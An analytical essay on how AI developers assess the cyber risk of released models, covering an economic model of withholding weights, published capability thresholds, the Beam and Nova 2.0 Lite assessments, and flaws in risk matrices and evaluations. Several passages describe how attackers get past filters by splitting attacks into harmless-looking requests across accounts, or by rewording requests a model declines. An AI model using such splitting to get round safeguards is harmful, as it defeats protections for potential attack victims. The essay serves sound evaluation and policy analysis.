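In an example with invented figures, a model produces 1,000 reports for $1,000, and 100 of them are genuine. Checking each report takes one hour, preparing each fix takes four, and reviewing each fix takes three, all at $100 an hour. The total is $171,000, or $1,710 per fix. If the model were free, the cost per fix would fall only to $1,700. If it were free but produced only 50 genuine reports in 1,000, the cost per fix would rise to $2,700. Open weights therefore save defenders little on this kind of work unless the model is also accurate or the defenders had no usable model before.

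### A model of whom withholding delays

The economic model in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* is meant to combine benefit and harm in one calculation. It compares four policies: keeping control of access, giving selected defenders the model before a public release, publishing the weights with safeguards, and publishing them with minimal restrictions.

The calculation adds up benefits to all users over time and subtracts the harm from attacks. It also subtracts a one-time cost for losses that arise because nobody can recall the weights. It divides the people affected into sophisticated attackers, opportunistic attackers and defenders. When a developer withholds a model, sophisticated attackers and defenders look for substitutes, such as another developer's release. If a group finds them at a rate of λ per year, its average wait is 1/λ years. What a release adds for that group after t years is:

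Added capability = usefulness of the model × e^(−λt)

The second factor is the chance that the group would still have no substitute. This makes the gain counterfactual for attackers and defenders alike. The paper's illustrative rates give the following values after one year:

| Group | Average wait for a substitute | Chance of still having none |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 1.05 years | 39 per cent |
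| Defenders | 1.43 years | 50 per cent |
| Opportunistic attackers | Very long | Close to 100 per cent |

If the model is equally useful to everyone, releasing it adds the most for opportunistic attackers, followed by defenders and then sophisticated attackers. Different rates of finding substitutes for the model could reverse the order of the last two. If sophisticated attackers found substitutes at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5, a release would add 3.7 times as much for those attackers as for defenders.

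Withholding a model gives defenders an advantage in access over sophisticated attackers only if defenders find substitutes faster. If attackers are faster, they get the capability while defenders wait. Even then, release isn't necessarily better, because withholding may still stop many opportunistic attacks. In a simplified version of the theoretical model, withholding can be better if sophisticated attackers find substitutes slowly, and release better if they find them quickly. But withholding is better at any speed if opportunistic misuse is severe enough, and release is better at any speed if the benefits to users are large enough.

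The paper compares four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumed values. Open weights with safeguards come out best in 43.6 per cent of them, early access for defenders in 31.3 per cent, controlled access in 18.3 per cent and minimal restrictions in 6.8 per cent. These shares depend on the ranges chosen for the values, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access comes out best in 7.7 per cent of cases with narrower ranges and 32.3 per cent with wider ones. The assumed size of the public benefit matters at least as much as how fast attackers find substitutes. Controlled access comes out best in 31.5 per cent of cases when the assumed benefit is in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 6.5 per cent when it is in the highest quarter.

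The model's assumption that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently is an especially doubtful simplification, because a rival's open-weight release reaches both on the same day. The paper acknowledges that it leaves out such shared events.

### What existing data cannot settle

The paper lists six kinds of information that the model needs and nobody has measured:

1. How long sophisticated attackers take to get an adequate substitute by any route.
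2. How long different defenders take to get one legally, and what it costs them.
3. How long defenders take to turn access into working protection.
4. How many attackers only a free public release would enable, and how much harm they would do.
5. How much extra defensive work wider access produces, and whether it is cheaper to turn a model's abilities into attacks or into protection.
6. How often providers' safeguards block legitimate defensive work, how long an exemption takes, and whether sensitive records can stay with the defender.

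AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months doesn't establish when a well-funded group would gain a given capability. The group might steal a closed model sooner, or take months to start using an open one. The cost of running a model doesn't include staff, hardware or the work of fixing the flaws it finds. Providers could record how often they refuse identified incident responders and how long an exemption takes. Counting the attackers enabled by a free release is much harder, because nobody can see who runs a private copy.

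## How qualitative ratings are reached and where they fail

Nobody has measured most of the quantities needed for a full comparison of harm and benefit, so developers usually rate a model's cyber risk in words, such as "Limited" or "below the critical threshold". The developer defines the ratings, runs tests, interprets the results and announces which rating applies. Outsiders can sometimes repeat the tests but can rarely check how the developer interpreted the results.

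### Capability thresholds

Many large developers have published policies that list in advance the abilities they would treat as dangerous. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve of these policies and defines capability thresholds as the points at which specific abilities would pose severe risk and require new protective measures.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), these thresholds, which are based on what a model can do, are a compromise between limits on training computing power and limits on risk. What a model can do is easier to measure than risk and a better guide to danger than computing power. A limit on computing power is easy to apply, but more computing power doesn't always mean more danger. Limiting risk would be more direct, but estimates of future risk are too uncertain to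 apply reliably.

The Forum listed its members' cyber thresholds in February 2026. The table shortens them and gives only the "High" level for Microsoft and OpenAI.

| Company | Attacker named | What would cross the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Moderately skilled | Material help with finding new, high-value flaws and automating attacks that use them |
| Anthropic | None | Significantly improving or automating sophisticated, destructive attacks |
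| Google DeepMind | None | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Meta | None | Any of three outcomes, such as an automated break-in at a large organisation that follows best security practice |
| Microsoft | Low to medium skill | Meaningful help with highly disruptive or destructive attacks |
| OpenAI | None | Automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice |

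Most of these thresholds depend on a word such as "material", "significant" or "meaningful". The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers must judge for themselves how much uplift is significant, which makes their verdicts hard to compare. It also finds little agreement on what counts as best security practice, so two assessors who watched the same attack could disagree about whether a model had crossed Meta's threshold.

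### How Beam received a "Limited" rating

The company Reflection released Beam, its first open-weight model, in November 2026 and rated its cyber risk as Limited. The *Beam Model Technical Report* defines Limited as no material shift in the balance between attackers and defenders, and no material expansion of threats compared with similar open-weight models. A Critical rating requires a decisive contribution to a severe attack on critical infrastructure, or to a broader weakening of defenders' position. The contribution must also be one that neither a released open model nor a leading model without strong safeguards could have made. Reflection defines no cyber rating between the two, so it is unclear how it would rate a contribution that was material but not decisive.

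Reflection tested Beam on 50 capture-the-flag challenges from Irregular. Forty test single skills, and ten require a long sequence of steps. Beam worked alone, with up to 1,000 commands per challenge, and got credit only for finding the exact flag. The two best models in the comparison solved 31 of the 50.

Beam solved 9 of the 14 easy challenges, about half of the 21 medium ones, and failed the only expert one. On the 14 hard challenges, where the models solved between one and six each, it had the second-highest score. Reflection reports that most models solved all or nearly all of the easy challenges, so Beam did worse than most on easy tasks but better than most on hard ones. This odd pattern may come from a problem with the test set-up. Reflection used its own general-purpose harness, which it had not tuned for security work, and it acknowledges that a stronger harness could raise the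 score substantially.

Reflection judged that Beam was a capable assistant for routine attacks but could not carry out a difficult one from start to finish, and that it was about level with comparable open-weight models. In Irregular's own evaluation, Beam's average success rate ranged from 43 to 60 per cent across categories of single tasks, and it completed none of the long scenarios. Irregular concluded that Beam could give skilled operators limited help with narrow tasks but, in the form tested, did not materially change the threat. Neither account of the cyber tests mentions a copy retrained for attacks, which a determined attacker might build from the weights.

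The tests are the easiest part of this assessment to follow, although outsiders can't repeat them. Irregular keeps the challenges private, which is reasonable because it stops models from memorising published solutions. The larger problem is that Reflection sets no figure for a "material" change. Reflection also says it considered "broader societal factors", including how little the model adds to existing tools and how much open release helps defenders. It doesn't explain how much weight it gave these factors or measure the help to defenders. A reader therefore can't tell whether Beam got a low rating because the risk was low or because Reflection expected the benefits to offset it.

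### How Nova 2.0 Lite stayed below Amazon's threshold

Amazon's Nova 2.0 Lite is a closed-weight model, but its January 2026 assessment is a useful comparison because Amazon tested it against a threshold set in advance. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) defines the critical cyber threshold as the ability to enable a non-expert to find and exploit high-value flaws, beyond what existing public tools and research make possible.

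The evaluation began with automated tests. Nova scored above 85 per cent on general questions about security. On Cybench, a public set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, it scored 7.5 per cent higher than the earlier Nova 1.0 Pro. If that means percentage points, the difference is three challenges. Most of the improvement was on easy tasks, and several successes depended on guidance.

Expert testers then tried Nova on practice networks from Hack The Box. They let it work alone, gave it extra context where it had failed, and finally worked alongside it. Krishna and colleagues report that Nova did not cross the threshold. They mention a marginal improvement in cloud security testing, "within 10% of human baseline", but don't describe the baseline. They also don't give the number of testers or tasks, or any success rates, for this part of the assessment. The expert tests bear more directly on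 the threshold than Cybench, which anyone can rerun, but readers have to trust Amazon's report of the result.

The assessment also describes some of Nova's failures as good behaviour. When the model analysed a flaw correctly but produced no working exploit, Krishna and colleagues took this as a sign that its abilities "naturally align" with education and defence. The verdict would be more convincing if they had distinguished between a model that can't write the exploit and one that declines to. Better tools might help the first, and rewording the request might be enough to get an exploit from the second.

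Krishna and colleagues say that external reviewers agreed the model was safe to release. They name outside auditors for automated AI research and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but none for cyber. Their conclusion about release also relies on Amazon's filters and monitoring, so it wouldn't apply if the model's weights were published.

### Low ratings while total risk rises

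Beam's rating compares it with other open-weight models, which keep improving. If, for example, each new release added 10 per cent to the total risk and a developer considered any increase below 20 per cent immaterial, eight releases in a row would each be rated Limited, but together they would more than double the total risk.

Reflection's definition of Critical has the same weakness. A model that only matches a dangerous model already in circulation can't be rated Critical, because the other model could have made the same contribution. This may be a reasonable way to judge what one more release adds, but it poorly describes how much danger the public faces.

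Amazon's threshold also shifts over time because it covers only help beyond what public tools provide, and a capable open-weight model is a public tool. An ability that would have crossed the threshold in 2025 might therefore not cross it after another developer publishes a model with the same ability.

A rating also depends on which models the developer chooses for comparison. Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework begins by selecting a reference class of comparable models. A developer that compares its model with the strongest open-weight models will find a smaller added risk than one that compares it with models of the same size. Both comparisons can be legitimate, but readers can't tell from a rating such as "Limited" which one the developer made.

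### How ordered categories can rank risks wrongly

Some assessors combine several ratings into one, usually with a risk matrix. This is a table with categories of likelihood along one side and severity along the other, where each cell gives an overall rating. For example, an assessor using a simple risk matrix might combine "high" severity with "low" exploitability to get "medium" risk.

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows that tables that rate risks by probability and severity can put them in the wrong order. In one example, probability and severity both run from 0 to 1, and each counts as high above 0.5 and low otherwise. The matrix rates a risk low if both are low, high if both are high, and medium if they differ. The actual size of a risk is its probability multiplied by its severity. If the more severe risks are also less likely, so that probability and severity always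 add up to 0.75, every risk rated medium is smaller than every risk rated low.

| Risk | Probability | Severity | Actual size | Matrix rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.65 (high) | 0.10 (low) | 0.065 | Medium |
| B | 0.40 (low) | 0.35 (low) | 0.140 | Low |
| C | 0.10 (low) | 0.65 (high) | 0.065 | Medium |

Risk B is more than twice as large as the other two but gets the lowest rating. Every risk rated low in this example has a size of at least 0.125, and every risk rated medium is smaller than that. Whenever the matrix gives two of these risks different ratings, it ranks them in the wrong order, so tossing a coin would be a better way to decide which to deal with first.

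It is plausible that probability falls as severity rises for cyber attacks, because cheap scams are common and attacks that disable essential services are rare. But Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's proof, points out that a matrix can also rank risks wrongly when the two are unrelated. Cox finds that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, in some cases less than 10 per cent. One reason is that very different risks can share a cell.

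Even the way an organisation numbers its categories can change how risks are ranked. A summary from the Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE) describes a review of 30 papers that recommended and used risk matrices. The reviewers found the rankings arbitrary, because there is no standard for assigning scores and switching from one common scoring practice to another can reverse the order of the risks.

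The problem of very different risks sharing one rating applies to Beam and Nova, although Cox's example doesn't directly apply because neither developer multiplied categories or looked up a cell. A model that barely helps anyone and a model whose help falls just short of a material change would both be rated Limited, and a reader who saw only the ratings would think them equal.

### How far raters agree

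A rating is also less useful if another assessor would have given a different one. CVSS, the scoring system for software flaws, is a good test case because it asks analysts detailed questions and calculates the score from their answers. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder et al., 2024) surveyed 196 CVSS users and found that they rated some aspects of common types of flaw inconsistently. When 59 of them rated the same flaws again, 68 per cent gave different severity ratings. Even small disagreements can change the rating, because 6.9 is "medium" and 7.0 is "high".

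Reflection measured agreement on a much narrower question. Three people separately labelled how models had responded to 600 requests, for example by answering, refusing, or pivoting to help with something else. Their agreement was 0.6 on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. It rose to 0.8 when Reflection merged refusals and pivots, which removed a distinction that people could disagree about but also lost information. Reflection published no such figure for the step from test results to a rating of "Limited", where there is far more room for disagreement.

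Raters can also disagree because they are rating different things. Zhang cites a comparison of six agencies that rate companies' environmental, social and governance performance. Correlations between the agencies' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 would be a perfect match. Differences in what the agencies chose to assess accounted for 38 per cent of the divergence. Similarly, two developers could both call a model's cyber risk "low" when one had considered beginner attackers and the other criminal gangs.

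### The attacker behind the verdict

Amazon's assessment shows how easily the assumed attacker can change. Its framework refers to a "moderately skilled actor", such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of attacks. Krishna and colleagues define the threshold by what a "non-expert" could do, but their conclusion is about "moderately skilled actors". A model might help a security student exploit a new flaw but be useless to a complete beginner. The change makes it hard to know which attacker the testers had in mind. It doesn't necessarily make the verdict too lenient, since a model that can't help the student exploit the flaw is unlikely to help the beginner do so.

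Other policies give less detail. Five of the twelve company policies in Zhang's survey do not describe the cyber attacker at all. The most specific, from the company Magic, describes a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have mostly not published such descriptions.

Each of Zhang's six attributes has four or five levels, and developers would choose one level for each attribute. The last column of the table shows Zhang's example of a small criminal group seeking quick profits.

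| Attribute | Lowest level | Highest level | Small criminal group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication with AI | Uses existing chat interfaces | Achieves things the field thought impossible | Builds tools around models (3 of 5) |
| Prior knowledge of the field | None | Intuitive mastery | Knows the concepts and can follow instructions (2 of 5) |
| Organisational capacity | One person or a few working together | An institution that preserves its knowledge | Five people with informal leadership (2 of 5) |
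| Infrastructure | What anyone can get | Large, permanent facilities | Purpose-built systems under its own control (3 of 4) |
| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | $50,000 to $1 million (3 of 5) |
| Time | Under a day | Over six months | A day to a week (2 of 5) |

This group has the equipment and the AI skills but knows little about its targets. Zhang therefore suggests testing whether a model speeds up research on targets and reduces the expertise an attack requires. A lone graduate researcher in microbiology who wanted to build a weapon would instead have plenty of knowledge but little money or experience with AI. Calling them both "moderately capable" would hide that they need different help.

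The number of attempts a test should allow also depends on the attacker's money and time. Suppose a model succeeds in 2 per cent of its attempts at a task, independently each time. An attacker who can make five attempts has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one success, while one who can make 100 has about an 87 per cent chance. An assessor could justifiably describe the same model as "rarely successful" or "usually successful", depending on which attacker they assumed.

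Zhang argues that organisations worried about different attackers can still use a common list, because the taxonomy doesn't require them to agree, only to make their disagreements visible. This is a good argument, but the levels still leave room for interpretation. Zhang describes the criminal group's skill with AI as "intermediate" but rates it "advanced", and describes its infrastructure as "rented" but places it at the level for self-controlled systems. If Zhang's own example is open to question, other users will probably disagree about harder cases.

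### Attacks split into harmless-looking parts

The Frontier Model Forum warns that attackers can get past filters on hosted models by splitting an attack into requests that each look minor, especially if they spread the requests over several accounts. Splitting an attack this way can also distort a rating, because many tests score one request at a time.

Reflection reports that Beam refused or redirected 88.9 per cent of harmful requests. Each turn of a test conversation was labelled harmless or harmful, and Beam passed by answering the harmless turns and declining the harmful ones. Every conversation with several turns included at least one openly or ambiguously harmful request, so the test didn't cover attacks made up entirely of requests that look innocent. A model that helped with every step of such an attack would get full marks, because refusing a request labelled harmless counts as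 a failure.

Reflection's internal testing comprised more than 2,000 attempts and covered 19 types of manipulation. One type was splitting tasks, but Reflection doesn't report a separate result for it.

Splitting also matters for tests of capability. Beam completed roughly half of Irregular's single tasks and none of the long scenarios, and Irregular's verdict depends partly on that contrast. But a person can do the planning and leave the single tasks to the model. If a model had a 50 per cent chance of completing each step of a five-step attack, it would finish about 3 per cent of the time when working alone with one attempt per step. If a person could recognise a failed step and give the model up to three attempts at each, the chance would rise to about 51 per cent. Real steps differ in difficulty and some failures alert defenders, so this example overstates the improvement. Still, a model's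 failure to finish an attack alone is weak evidence about what a competent person could do with it.

### What a failed test can and cannot show

Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told the Canadian House of Commons that existing tests can reveal a dangerous AI system but cannot prove that one is safe. A model that breaks into a test network has the ability to do so, but one that fails may lack the ability, or may have refused, run out of attempts or worked with poor software.

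Small samples make this worse. A model that succeeds 26 per cent of the time would fail ten attempts in a row about one time in 20, so ten failures do not rule out a success rate that would be very useful to an attacker.

In rating Beam on biology, Reflection drew a firm conclusion from a weak negative result. It compared ten people who used Beam with ten who used Kimi K3 on a task meant to measure dangerous assistance. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi K3 users scored zero, and Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. But one person in ten scoring above zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 45 per cent, and comparing two models can't show how much either helps compared with having no model. The result supports the weaker claim that Beam did not clearly help more than Kimi K3.

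Some developers have admitted that dangerous capabilities are hard to rule out. Anthropic said in February 2026 that, even after extensive testing, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. It added that ruling out that a model has reached the next threshold might soon be difficult or impossible with current methods.

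Krueger is right about proof, but failures are still evidence. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) argue in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* that a clear failure on a simplified task can be enough to rule out elevated risk. Their example is HonestCyberEval, a test that shows the model which code contains deliberately planted flaws. A model that still can't exploit them is unlikely to find and exploit unknown flaws in a large program. Success is much weaker evidence of danger, because real attackers don't get such hints. Ruling out elevated risk this way works best when the test is easier than the attack and the evaluators have made a serious effort to help the model succeed.

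Even a sound negative result can become outdated. Reflection published Beam's weights, so anyone can connect the model to better software than the harness used in the tests. That could change its score and also its position relative to other models, as in Booz Allen's tests. The same doubt applies to OpenAI's 2025 finding that gpt-oss had not reached "High".

### The case for qualitative ratings

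Despite these failures, numerical estimates are not necessarily better. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), which criticises matrices, acknowledges that people value them for their simplicity and often use them when they have little or no data. Data on attacks with open-weight models are scarce. A developer that calls the risk "limited" and explains why at least makes clear that it is giving a judgement, whereas announcing expected damage of $43 million would suggest that it knew much more than it did.

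Numerical models can also reverse a ranking, as a matrix can, if they multiply averages. Suppose one type of attack has two equally common forms. The first succeeds 90 per cent of the time and causes a loss of $100,000, and the second succeeds 10 per cent of the time and causes a loss of $900,000. Multiplying the average chance of success (50 per cent) by the average loss ($500,000) gives an expected loss of $250,000 per attempt, but the true figure is $90,000. Another type of attack that always has a 40 per cent chance of causing a $500,000 loss has an expected loss of $200,000. The calculation from averages would wrongly rank it below the first type.

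A qualitative rating can also combine evidence that has no common unit, such as a test score, an expert's opinion and the age of the defences. The Frontier Model Forum recommends this kind of overall judgement for cyber thresholds, because a single test will seldom be enough to determine whether a model has crossed one.

Qualitative ratings are easiest to defend when the developer shows its reasoning. Reflection defines its rating, publishes scores by difficulty and discusses the limits of its tests, so a reader has enough information to dispute the rating. Amazon's expert tests give a reader much less information. In both cases, the word used for the rating doesn't convey uncertainty, since "limited" reads the same whether the evidence behind it is strong or weak. A range, such as Murray and colleagues' $8.8 million to $1.75 billion for ransomware damage, makes the uncertainty obvious.

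### What makes an evaluation suitable

Better tests would leave less to judgement, but they cost money, and a regulator must decide how much testing it can demand. Since August 2025, European Union law has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate the systemic risks these models may create. It also requires the regulator's demands to be proportionate. Mougan and colleagues, drawing on workshops held by the European Commission's AI Office, explain what proportionality could mean for an evaluation. The evaluation must be suitable, meaning informative enough about the risk, and necessary, meaning that no cheaper or less intrusive evaluation would be as informative. Its burden must also not clearly outweigh its value.

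They give four criteria for suitability. Applied to the cyber tests of Beam and Nova, the criteria produce mixed results.

| Criterion | What it requires | Beam | Nova 2.0 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | Conditions like those of a real attack | Isolated challenges without active defenders | Practice networks that resemble company systems |
| Sensitive | Able to detect meaningful changes in performance | Most models solve nearly all the easy challenges, and there is only one expert challenge | Little room for improvement on general knowledge questions, more on Cybench |
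| Specific | Closely tied to the risk in question | Tests attack skills, but not finding new flaws on a large scale | Knowledge questions are only indirectly relevant; the expert tests are closer |
| Rigorous | Sound and reliable measurement | Exact, automatic marking, but private challenges | Public automated tests, but few figures from the expert tests |

To assess necessity and balance, Mougan and colleagues compare three tests of how well a model finds and exploits flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval is cheap and gives the model strong hints. BountyBench is closer to how security experts work and covers more kinds of task, but it is harder to set up. CyberGym uses many more flaws, so its statistics are more reliable, but it probably costs the most. A regulator could start with HonestCyberEval and require the others if the model did well or the result was unclear. This would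 save the developers of weak models a lot of money.

How much evaluation a model needs depends partly on how it is released. Mougan and colleagues list open-source availability among the early signs of risk that could guide the choice of evaluation, and they would weigh the burden of evaluation against the provider's size. They also put considerable emphasis on continuing until the evaluators are confident enough in their estimate. That argument is especially strong for open weights, since the developer can't limit access if a later test gives a worse result. Small open-weight developers are a difficult case because they may be least able to afford the tests that an open release calls for.

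The Frontier Model Forum gives more practical advice, which is that developers should state their assumptions about the attacker and link each threat they worry about to a particular test. They should also check whether the model removes known bottlenecks, such as finding a new flaw or moving through a network, significantly better than other available resources do. The Forum describes testing a model before and after adding safeguards, and again close to release. For open-weight models, the results without safeguards matter most.

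Zhang would also have an independent body confirm that a developer had described its assumed attackers and tested the model accordingly, then record the attacker profiles and results in a public register. This would make it harder for developers to choose the attacker after seeing the scores, but it wouldn't establish whether they had chosen the right attacker or how much help to that attacker is too much. The criteria proposed by Mougan and colleagues have a similar limit. They call for research on how to compare the information from different evaluations, but accept that the final balance between information and burden will still require a value judgement.
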